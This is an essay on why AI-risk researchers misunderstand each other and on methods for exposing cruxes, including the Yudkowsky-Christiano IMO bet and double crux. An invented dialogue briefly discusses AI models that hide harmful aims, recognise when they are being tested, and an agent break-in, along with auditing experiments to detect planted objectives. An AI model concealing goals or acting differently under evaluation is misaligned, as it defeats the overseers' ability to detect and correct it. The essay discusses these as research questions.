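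People also overestimate their own understanding. In a 2002 paper, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked Yale graduate students to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and cylinder locks. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of some of the devices and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and fell further when they had to answer a question such as how to pick the lock. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts such as capital cities, and it nearly disappeared for the plots of films. People seem to be most overconfident about how things work, and causal beliefs about AI are beliefs of this kind.

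Even people trained in a subject can overestimate how well they can explain it, as graduates did when Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil asked them about topics from their own college subjects in a 2016 study. An AI researcher could therefore feel certain that training produces power-seeking systems, or that it doesn't, and notice the missing steps in their argument only when they try to write it down. Even then, they may not change their mind. In 2021, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated an earlier experiment on political policies. People who had to explain how a policy worked admitted that they understood it less well than they had thought, but their positions on it did not become more moderate.

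People who can't see an opponent's reasoning clearly tend to imagine that it is extreme. The research group More in Common surveyed about 2,100 Americans for its 2019 report *The Perception Gap*. Democrats and Republicans each thought that about 55% of the other party held extreme views, but the true figure was about 30%. More educated people were no more accurate, and among Democrats, they were less accurate about Republicans.

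No comparable survey of AI researchers seems to exist. Many researchers have published their risk estimates, so they are more likely to be wrong about what another's estimate implies than about the estimate itself. For instance, a concerned researcher may assume that a sceptic considers AI harmless, but one sceptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration wrote that a 1% risk is high.

### Knowledge that is hard to state

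The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". We can recognise a friend's face among thousands but can't say how. In an earlier book, he worked out the rule that keeps a cyclist upright. For a given angle of tilt, the curvature of the cyclist's path must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not enable anyone to ride.

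Polanyi thought that scientists depend on this kind of knowledge too, for example when they sense that a problem is promising. An engineer who has trained many AI systems may have a similar sense of which problems can be solved with more work, and a safety researcher may sense which proposed safeguards will fail.

Other knowledge can be stated, but explaining it takes too long. In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the gap between what a listener already accepts and what an argument assumes. A biologist can tell a physicist that evolution is the simplest explanation of the evidence, because both have learned why science prefers simple explanations. The same sentence means little to someone who hasn't. Yudkowsky speculates that people expect such gaps to be small because early humans lived in groups where everybody knew much the same things. So when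 a gap is large, the speaker thinks the listener is stubborn, and the listener thinks the speaker is making wild, unsupported claims.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had both worked on AI alignment for years and knew each other's writing well, but they disagreed about how suddenly AI would become powerful. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He therefore expected people to see AI transforming the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone.

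On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky commented on the essay as he read it, and the two men then debated in a chat. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) repeatedly encounter premises that one of them hasn't heard. Christiano had written in the essay that people could already build a slow but fully general AI if they tried, and that his argument for this was "too complicated to make here". Yudkowsky replied that he had no idea where this argument was heading and could not pass Christiano's ideological Turing test, which would require stating the view as Christiano would. Yudkowsky also wrote that his own intuitive generalisations from experience ruled out the smooth progress Christiano expected, but that he did not know how to convey them.

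Christiano and Yudkowsky also lacked a common vocabulary. When Christiano proposed to measure how fast researchers were improving AI, Yudkowsky asked what would even go on the vertical axis of the graph. "You think in a different language than I do," he told him.

The conversation uncovered a missing premise. Christiano had assumed that anyone who expects an AI to end the world out of nowhere should also expect AI products to start earning $100 billion a year just as suddenly. Since Yudkowsky made no such prediction, his view looked inconsistent. But Yudkowsky also believed that regulation and bureaucracy would keep even very capable AI from earning much before the world ended. Christiano called this his main update from the conversation. He still thought Yudkowsky's view was wrong, but he no longer thought it implied sudden jumps in revenue.

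### The search for a bet

Christiano wanted predictions on the record. He said that he kept seeing evidence for Yudkowsky's view and more evidence against it, and that bets would correct for hindsight and for his own inability to simulate what the view predicted. They discussed several subjects:

- Christiano expected Codex, OpenAI's programming model, to earn less than $10 million a year at first and then double its income annually. Yudkowsky said he'd have no right to be surprised if it stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two.
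- Christiano predicted that the chip maker Nvidia would lose ground to other companies exposed to AI. Yudkowsky had no opposing forecast. Nvidia went on to become the world's most valuable company, so Christiano lost to the market, but Yudkowsky gained nothing.
- Christiano thought the world economy would very likely grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that this would favour Christiano's view, but he could win the bet only if the world ended first.

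Yudkowsky later said the difficulty arose because he and Christiano would extrapolate the same straight lines for the next few years. By his account, he expected business as usual until the world ended abruptly, while Christiano expected smooth growth until the world ended smoothly. Christiano replied that if they really agreed about the near future, Yudkowsky could not later cite what happened in it as evidence for his view.

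Talking longer did not clear everything up. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky also published a later session in which Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger was still confused about why people who expected gradual progress put so much weight on the claim that innovations rarely have much impact.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In the comments under the transcript, Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found a disagreement, over how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six very hard problems. Christiano at first put the chance of this happening by 2024 at about 1%. Yudkowsky put it at no less than 16% by the end of 2025. Christiano then studied past problems and medal thresholds and raised his figure.

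In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano set out the final terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in February 2022. They staked only credit for being right on whether an AI built before the contest would reach a gold-medal score, within the contestants' time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the single hardest problem, usually the sixth.

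In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved the first five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google's result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* and noted that only about 8% of contestants win gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes the IMO's president confirming Google's score. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its system's proofs. Neither system solved the sixth problem, so the event Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen.

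A comment under Christiano's post reports that he confirmed the outcome. Yudkowsky had therefore made the better forecast, but its implications for AI were less clear. While they were arranging the bet, Yudkowsky had suggested that early success at the IMO would be a sign of the future he expected, and that huge economic growth would be a sign of the one Christiano expected. Christiano had written that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he thought it would reveal little about deep facts of intelligence, or about whether progress is smooth in fields where many people compete, because few people had been working on AI that proves theorems.

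Shortly before the contest, he commented on the bet again on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, where the chance of gold then stood at 45%. He said he had overestimated the difficulty of a task in his own field, and had probably kept his final figure too low out of a wish to be consistent. He also said AI's progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations. His main worry had been that a traditional theorem-proving program would get lucky in an easy year. The winning systems were general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English, so he was wrong about the likely route as well as the odds.

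Yudkowsky and Christiano understood even this carefully worded bet differently. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant a system built before that summer's contest. Christiano wrote that if a system had first succeeded in the autumn, the two of them "just weren't predicting the same event".

Other observers also disagreed about the result. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* treats it as a very big deal because the methods were general. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far beyond any system's ability.

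### How far should the bet move an onlooker?

Yudkowsky gave the result a probability of 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. This doubles the odds that his model is the right one, which information theorists call one bit of evidence. If there had been no gold medal, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, which is roughly an eighth of a bit. An onlooker who had considered the two models equally likely to be right would now give Yudkowsky's a 67% chance of being right.

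That treats each number as though it followed from a whole model of AI. Christiano pointed out that he and Yudkowsky had each thought about the question for a few hours at most. One reader thought the ratio should be more like 1.05, and Christiano agreed that doubling Yudkowsky's weight would be unreasonable as general advice.

Suppose there is a 25% chance that the two forecasts reflect the models behind them, and that otherwise gold had a 12% chance whichever model is right. The probability of gold is then 13% on Yudkowsky's model (0.25 × 16% + 0.75 × 12%) and 11% on Christiano's, so the ratio drops to about 1.18.

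| Credence in Yudkowsky's model before | After gold, if the forecasts reflect the models | After gold, if they probably don't |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 23% |
| 50% | 67% | 54% |
| 80% | 89% | 83% |

If catastrophe had a 90% chance on Yudkowsky's model and a 20% chance on Christiano's, the onlooker who began with 50% credence in each model would raise their estimate of the risk from 55% to about 58%, or to 67% with the full likelihood ratio of 2.

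More bets of this kind would help, but even if 16% were exactly the right probability each time, it would take about 85 independent ones to move an onlooker from 50% to 95%. Yudkowsky would lose about five out of six. He would gain one bit of evidence from each win and lose an eighth of a bit from each loss, for an average gain of about 0.05 bits per bet. He and Christiano found only one such bet. After the result, a reader wrote that they had lost track of which models had produced the disagreement.

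### "I see no good reason for this view"

Christiano could find no good reason why someone who expected sudden catastrophe from AI should not also expect sudden profits. Yudkowsky then mentioned regulation, which was a reason, whether or not it was a good one. Critics on both sides of the AI risk debate are often in Christiano's position, and what they take for an elementary mistake may depend on a premise they haven't heard.

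The harder a critic has looked for a good reason behind an expert's view, the more the failure to find one counts against that view. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a critic has read one interview with the expert. The critic has a 95% chance of finding no good reason if the expert has none, and a 60% chance of missing it if the expert has one. The likelihood ratio is then 95/60, or about 1.6, which raises a 50% suspicion that the expert has no good reason to only 61%. If hours of direct questioning reduced the chance of missing a good reason to 15%, the same failure would raise the suspicion to 86%. A critic who has only read an interview therefore has much weaker grounds for calling the expert irrational than one who has questioned the expert for hours.

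Most disputes about AI risk are about what would cause what, and an unstated premise can make a great difference to those judgements. It can't make contradictory stated probabilities consistent, though, or correct a factual error that the conclusion depends on.

### What an unexplained model is worth to others

One objection is that anyone can claim to have reasons they can't express. If Yudkowsky can appeal to intuitions from experience, a sceptical engineer can appeal to years of building systems that fail in ordinary ways. An onlooker hears two confident people and has no way to choose between them. And if someone answers every criticism by saying that the critic hasn't understood yet, their view becomes impossible to criticise.

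An expert may still be right to rely on knowledge that he can't put into words. Polanyi's cyclist doesn't need to know the formula for keeping his balance. But other people trust the cyclist because they can watch him ride. They can't check Yudkowsky's or Christiano's intuitions about the arrival of superhuman AI in the same way, because that has never happened.

Christiano made a similar complaint in 2021. He told Yudkowsky that anyone who wants to say later that events proved him right has to "say something in advance" about what he expects. Bensinger thought critics were asking too much of forecasts. He said even a hundred predictions about AI benchmarks would provide only 1% to 10% of the evidence about how well someone reasons about AGI. If he is right, outsiders have to judge experts mainly by other evidence, such as their arguments, and they can't evaluate the parts of an argument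 they haven't heard.

A forecaster can earn trust without explaining anything if the forecasts are good enough. Discussing Christiano's prediction for Nvidia, Yudkowsky said that readers should be impressed by anyone who beats the market, even if no opponent has taken the other side. But this works only for a model that makes unusual predictions, and Yudkowsky says his own predicts much the same as everyone else's until shortly before the end. Until then, outsiders have little except his explanation to judge it by.

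## How can one find out what an opponent actually believes, and why?

Christiano found the missing premise in Yudkowsky's view only because he kept asking about it. Several people have tried to turn that kind of questioning into a method others can follow.

Methods for examining a disagreement can aim at understanding, agreement or accuracy. Two people understand each other if each can predict what the other would say, agree if their estimates are close together, and are accurate if their estimates are close to the truth. People can achieve one of these without the others. The forecasters of 2023 could summarise each other's arguments but still didn't converge. If one researcher puts the risk at 2%, another puts it at 40%, and they compromise on 21%, they agree. But if the evidence supports 5%, the first researcher's original estimate was more accurate.

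### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, developed a method called double crux. CFAR illustrates it with two people who disagree about whether schools should require uniforms. They look for another claim they disagree about, such as that uniforms stop rich and poor students from judging each other by their clothes. This claim is a double crux if the supporter would stop favouring uniforms on learning that it was false, and the opponent would accept them on learning that it was true. CFAR counts finding such a claim as success even before anyone has checked it, because the two people now agree about what would settle the argument.

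Sabien, in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, gives five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. Different probabilities for the same claim are enough.
2. Define the terms and pick a specific case.
3. List your own cruxes separately, then compare the lists.
4. Imagine that the shared crux has turned out each way, and check that you really would change your mind.
5. Repeat the process with the crux itself, until you reach something you can test.

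The second step matters because people can agree on a phrase but mean different things by it. Sabien mentions a team of CIA analysts in the 1950s who had all approved the phrase "serious possibility" for a report. When their colleague Sherman Kent asked what they meant by it, their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance.

The method often goes wrong at the third step. People name the reason they argue about most, which may not be the one their opinion depends on. Some people have no single crux because they hold, say, eight reasons, any five of which would be enough. CFAR advises them to say so and carry on. The method can also fail because both people know too little about the subject. A reader of Sabien's chapter describes a group who used double crux to discuss whether a surgeon was operating correctly. None of them knew any medicine, so they should have consulted a textbook instead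 of searching their own beliefs for a crux.

Sabien admits that the technique "has yet to receive formal study".

### A conversation between 2% and 40%

The following conversation and its numbers are invented. Ruth builds AI systems and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 2%. Marek works on AI safety and puts it at 40%.

Marek and Ruth begin with definitions. "Would you count a future where people survive but never get to make an important decision again?" Marek asks. Ruth would, so they are talking about the same outcome. They then spend ten minutes separately listing beliefs that might change their estimates. Both put timing first, since Ruth doesn't expect AGI before 2060 and Marek expects it by 2033.

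They have argued about those dates for years, so Marek tests whether timing is a crux. "Suppose you found out tonight that it's coming in 2033. What would your number be?" Ruth says 3%, maybe. "We'd still see these systems go wrong in small ways first, and we'd fix them." She asks him the reverse question, and he says that a delay until 2060 would bring him down to 35%. They cross timing off both lists as a false crux, because neither estimate would change much even if the other person were completely right about the dates.

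But Ruth has just given a reason that was on neither list. "What if you found out that we wouldn't see them go wrong in small ways first?" Marek asks. She says about 20%. "And if you found out that we would?" she asks. He says 5%, because companies might see the warnings and carry on anyway.

Ruth then asks what he means by a warning. She meant any failure that engineers notice, while he meant one alarming enough to make a company stop. They agree to ask whether any kind of AI failure that could kill more than 10,000 people will first happen publicly on a smaller scale, at least a year earlier, and they write down their answers.

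| | Chance that failures give warning | Risk of catastrophe if they do | Risk if they don't | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 95% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Marek | 30% | 5% | 55% | 40% |

Ruth's overall estimate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21%, and Marek's is 0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 55%. If Ruth adopted Marek's 30% and kept her other answers, her estimate would rise from 2% to 15%. If Marek adopted Ruth's 95% and kept his other answers, his estimate would fall from 40% to 7.5%. Their disagreement about warnings therefore explains much of the gap, though not all of it.

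Next they ask each other why. Ruth thinks weaker systems with the same flaw will act on it clumsily, so engineers will notice. Marek thinks a system clever enough to do great harm will also know when people are testing it. Ruth brings up the break-in by OpenAI's agents, which people discovered and stopped. "That shows the careless ones get caught," Marek says. Each of them had already fitted the incident into their own view, so to test those views they need a result that neither of them knows yet.

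They agree on an experiment. An outside group trains a hidden harmful aim into some copies of a new model and leaves the other copies alone. Auditors who don't know which copies are which have six weeks to find the aims. The group repeats this with each new generation of models until the end of 2029. The auditors pass if, in the most capable generation, they find at least 80% of the hidden aims and wrongly accuse no more than one clean copy in ten. (Researchers at Anthropic ran a small exercise of this kind in 2025, with one altered model, and three of the four teams found its hidden objective.)

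Ruth cautions that auditors in an experiment will look harder than a busy company would, and Marek that a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. They agree that the auditors have an 80% chance of passing if failures generally give warning and a 20% chance if they don't. Marek's probability that the auditors pass is then 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20, or 38%. If they passed, his probability that failures generally give warning would rise from 30% to 0.24/0.38, or about 63%.

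| | Ruth's risk estimate | Marek's risk estimate | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2% | 40% | 38 |
| If the auditors pass | 1.3% | 23% | 22 |
| If the auditors fail | 4.5% | 50% | 46 |

A failure would make both of them more worried but leave them further apart in percentage points. Ruth imagines reading that the auditors had failed, and notices that she would want to blame them. So she and her opponent choose two auditing groups they both trust and write down the names. They still disagree about what happens without warning: she says 21% and he says 55%. They start a new round on whether people could recover from a severe failure.

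### The ideological Turing test

In Alan Turing's test, a computer tries to pass for a human. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a political version on Econlib (2011), after Paul Krugman claimed that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. Caplan suggested putting himself in a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. A reader who guessed at random would pick the impostor one time in six.

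The judges have to hold the view in question. As one reader of the post remarked, a liberal posing as a conservative would fool other liberals much more easily than he would fool conservatives. Caplan adds that a fair comparison needs people from the same field. We learn very little about AI researchers from one who can't explain a philosopher's theory of consciousness.

Charlotte Brand, Daniel Brady and Tom Stafford tried a written version of this test on 1,200 people in Britain, 200 from each side of three disputed topics. Participants gave reasons for their own position and for the opposite one, and opponents rated those reasons. A participant passed if opponents agreed with the participant's arguments at least as much as with arguments from their own side, and many did. Those who passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational. Charitable people may simply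 listen better, so this doesn't show that learning to pass makes people more charitable.

The test can reward imitation over understanding. In *How to Make Me Lose an Ideological Turing Test*, Caplan says he could fail on questions about current events, which he doesn't follow, or on questions that call for a political mood. A sceptic who understands the argument might likewise fail to pass as a safety researcher because she doesn't know the jargon. A better test would be to have her predict an opponent's answers to questions she hasn't heard him discuss. If Ruth had guessed that Marek would put the risk without warnings at 90%, his actual answer of 55% would have shown her that he is less fatalistic than she thought.

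Caplan also makes the stronger claim that a position is less likely to be correct if people can explain it properly and still reject it. We can't use this rule to decide who is right about AI risk, because it counts against both groups of forecasters from 2023.

### Rapoport's rules

In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gives four rules for criticising someone. He credits them to Anatol Rapoport, a game theorist who also studied conflict.

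1. Restate the other person's position so clearly and fairly that they wish they had put it that way themselves.
2. List the points on which you agree, especially any that most people would dispute.
3. Say what you have learned from them.
4. Only then criticise.

Under the first rule, the opponent judges the summary. If Ruth tells Marek, "You think we can't infer much about the failures we miss from the ones we catch," he can correct her at once. But a premise he never mentions will be missing from her summary, and he may approve it anyway.

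The closest experimental evidence comes from Emile Bruneau and Rebecca Saxe (2012), who paired Israelis with Palestinians, and white Americans with Mexican immigrants, for short online exchanges. One person described the difficulties of their group's life, and the other summarised it in their own words. Attitudes towards the other side improved most among Palestinians and Mexican immigrants after describing, and among Israelis and white Americans after summarising. So a good summary can improve relations, but the study didn't test whether summarising made anyone's beliefs more accurate.

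Dennett admits that he struggles to follow the rules, and that some opponents don't deserve the effort. People can also follow the rules mechanically, complimenting an opponent before each attack, and the opponent will usually notice.

### Steelmanning

Steelmanning an argument means building the strongest version of it you can. This helps you find out whether its conclusion is true, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. If a safety researcher argues poorly that AI will deceive its makers, a sceptic who wants to know whether it will should look for better arguments.

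Steelmanning an opponent's argument is a poor way to find out what the opponent believes. People strengthen an argument by adding premises they find plausible, and those are often the premises their opponent rejects. Suppose Ruth thinks that hidden aims are far-fetched but that terrorists could misuse AI. She might "improve" Marek's case into one about terrorists, which would sound more sensible to her. But Marek never made that case, and safeguards against terrorists would do nothing about the hidden aims he worries about. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague, argued in a 2022 LessWrong essay that steelmanning is a niche tool for this reason, and that being able to pass an opponent's ideological Turing test matters more. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that one must hear arguments from people who actually believe them.

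Ruth can easily avoid this confusion by telling her opponent, "Here is an argument for your conclusion that I find stronger than yours. Do you accept it?" If he says no, she has still learned something about his view.

Steelmanning resembles an exercise that psychologists have tested. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had people evaluate studies of the death penalty. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did little. They weighed the evidence more evenly when told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite. In that exercise, though, people imagine a different result rather than construct an opponent's argument.

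### Adversarial collaboration

Daniel Kahneman popularised the term adversarial collaboration because he disliked the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder, in which scientists rarely concede anything. He published a protocol for it with Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig in 2001. The opponents agree on a study, and each says in advance which results would change their mind and how they would interpret unwelcome ones. A neutral arbiter records these answers and controls the data. Both sides accept that the first study will probably be inconclusive, and each may propose another. They publish together, but if one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other side.

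Mellers was the arbiter in that first exercise, about whether people judge probabilities better when they see them as frequencies. Kahneman and Hertwig ran the experiments and still interpreted the results differently. Kahneman's later collaboration with Matthew Killingsworth went better. Kahneman had reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stops rising above a certain income, and Killingsworth reported in 2021 that it keeps rising. In 2023 they reanalysed Killingsworth's data, again with Mellers, and found that happiness levels off only among the least happy people. They also explained why each had missed part of the pattern.

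Killingsworth and Kahneman could settle their dispute because the data already existed. A forum post, *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, warns that arguments about AI rest largely on thought experiments, so the two sides may find nothing to test. The author considers bad faith the main danger, since a participant who only wants to prove the other side wrong will ruin the project. The work is also demanding, and a commenter recalls that many teams dropped out of Scott Alexander's 2019 adversarial collaboration contest.

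Even a good collaboration may not change its participants' minds. In a 2022 lecture, Kahneman said that, to a first approximation, people don't change their minds about anything that matters. He had noticed that both he and his opponents became remarkably clever at explaining away results they disliked. The protocol has participants say in advance how they would interpret possible results, to make this harder.

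### A statement both sides could sign

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years. Two of its best-known critics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had argued in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. The two sides then tried something less formal, which led to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published on 12 November.

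It grew out of a two-day workshop that CSET held in July 2025. Participants from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who had talked with all of them, wrote the first draft. The others rewrote it several times until each was satisfied that it represented their views.

The statement lists eleven points of agreement. It uses "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them but faster and more cheaply.

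| Subject | What both sides accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | AI will be a normal technology until it arrives, but not afterwards if it arrives within a decade | Whether it will. The *AI 2027* authors' medians are 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect it any time soon |
| Benchmarks | AI will probably match human experts on most existing ones within a few years | How much high scores reveal about doing a real job |
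| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and nobody should rely on it as the only defence | Whether other controls would hold against strong AGI |
| Automated AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether automation would make progress explode or run into limits such as a lack of real-world data |

Although they expect very different futures, they also agreed that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and that whistleblowers need better protection.

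The first row of the table is close to a double crux. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view has failed if strong AGI arrives within ten years. This commitment is real but easy to make, since hardly anyone would call a machine normal if it could do almost anything a person can. They also think that no laboratory will build strong AGI by scaling up language models, because strong AGI would have to learn from long contact with the real world. Whether AI needs that contact is probably the more useful crux, since researchers could test it before strong AGI exists.

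Some of the agreement depends on loose wording. None of the authors would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. People who put the chance of this at 20% and at 70% could both sign that sentence. If each author gave a probability for every point, readers could see how much of the agreement was real.

The authors said they were still working together on metrics that would show early which of the two futures was coming. Until they have such metrics, they face the same difficulty Yudkowsky and Christiano had when they looked for bets.

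### Help from machines

Language models can now do some of the arbiter's work. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a group of pictures. Two camps disagreed about whether the error grows when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewer lives. The models extracted each camp's claims, organised them and proposed experiments. The researchers then improved the designs and ran two studies, which found that the error does grow in that case. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer in their confidence in the main hypotheses.

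Mellers and colleagues did not compare their AI-assisted collaboration with one that didn't use AI, so nobody knows how much the models contributed. The experiments themselves may have produced the convergence. A model could still save time in the dispute about AI risk by sorting hundreds of claims, but it couldn't supply results that won't exist until 2100.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger project in which small groups of ordinary people in Britain discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted 16 possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings as votes to choose a winner. Members criticised the winning statement, and the system revised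 it.

Participants preferred the AI's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time. The human mediators were other participants with brief training, not professionals. Groups became less evenly split, with the gap between the two sides of a question widening by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the share that reached unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When people only read and rated each other's opinions, their groups moved no closer to agreement.

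The AI may not have been the main cause of the convergence. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that any good mediator might have the same effect. The system also doesn't check facts, so a group of misinformed people could converge on a falsehood. Participants reported no change in their view in 60% of rounds, and opinions on Brexit did not change.

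No independent team seems to have replicated these results, but several critics have questioned the design. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects that the system's voting rule can override a minority to please a slight majority. Tessler and colleagues had found that revised statements gave minority opinions slightly more weight than their numbers warranted, but only on average, so a particular group might not get that extra weight. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg are concerned that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it more objective than it was. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, complains that the system gives people a secondary role in their own discussion.

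According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), another critic, Volpe, thinks that aiming for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. This objection is especially relevant to AI risk. Ruth and Marek could both endorse a statement that advanced AI carries serious risks and deserves more safety research. A mediator seeking wide approval would probably produce a statement like that, and readers would never learn that Ruth's and Marek's estimates of the risk differ by a factor of twenty.

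Other systems encourage people to explain themselves. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, an AI assistant suggested more considerate wording to people in a divisive online chat, who could accept, edit or ignore each suggestion. The conversations improved, and participants became more willing to understand opposing views, but their opinions on policy didn't systematically change. *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments with 5,000 people in all. In the first, an AI asked people to spell out the arguments for their positions on a gun regulation. This moderated extreme positions more than ordinary reflective writing did. A more moderate position is not necessarily more accurate, since an extreme position can be correct.

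### Does any of this make beliefs more accurate?

There is very little evidence that methods for understanding an opponent make people's beliefs more accurate. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to use double crux, Rapoport's rules or steelmanning and then checked for this effect. Studies of AI mediators measured agreement rather than accuracy, and studies of the ideological Turing test measured understanding.

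Ordinary discussion can improve accuracy when someone can demonstrate the right answer. In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle that only 9% solved alone, but 75% of groups solved. Discussion may also help with forecasts of world events. In the tournament that first identified superforecasters, people randomly assigned to teams predicted more accurately than people who worked alone. But those forecasters learned the outcomes within months, and nobody can demonstrate the right p(doom) in a conversation.

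Someone could test double crux cheaply on questions that resolve within a year. The organisers would pair forecasters who disagree and randomly assign each pair to double crux, to an ordinary discussion, or to exchanging only their estimates. The last group is essential because averaging two estimates usually improves accuracy even without discussion. Double crux would be worth the time only if it improved accuracy more than averaging does. Even then, the result would be only indirect evidence about forecasts for 2100.

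For now, these methods are easier to recommend for understanding an opponent than for improving accuracy. Ruth will probably learn more about Marek's view by questioning him directly for an hour than by spending another hour reading about people like him.

### When to stop trying

All of these methods except steelmanning depend on the opponent answering honestly. Sabien recommends assuming good faith unless there is clear evidence against it, and compares this to guessing the colours of marbles drawn from a bag in which 70% are black. Always guessing black will be wrong 30% of the time, while guessing white at random for three marbles in ten will be wrong 42% of the time. The comparison works for strangers, but it assumes that you can't see the marble, and after several conversations with the same person you have better evidence than the average for people in general.

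You have good reason to stop the discussion if an opponent keeps repeating a version of your view that you have already corrected, or if he agrees that a claim is his crux and then replaces it with a new one as soon as the evidence goes against him. Failing to name any crux is much weaker evidence of bad faith, because honest people often can't say what their opinion depends on.

A person who wants to win also has a reason to hide the real crux, perhaps in a list of eleven supporting points, as Sabien notes. This is likely on a debate stage or in a lawsuit, where admitting what would change your mind helps the other side. An angry opponent may think a question about his underlying reasons is a trap. CFAR suggests first explaining what would change your own mind, but accepts that this may fail too. Two people who have lost their tempers in public might have a better discussion in private a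 week later.

The effort is also wasted if the two sides want different things. A company that opposes a safety rule because of its cost may understand the regulator perfectly, and its lobbyist has no reason to say what evidence would make him accept the rule. The regulator would learn more by asking for the company's test results.
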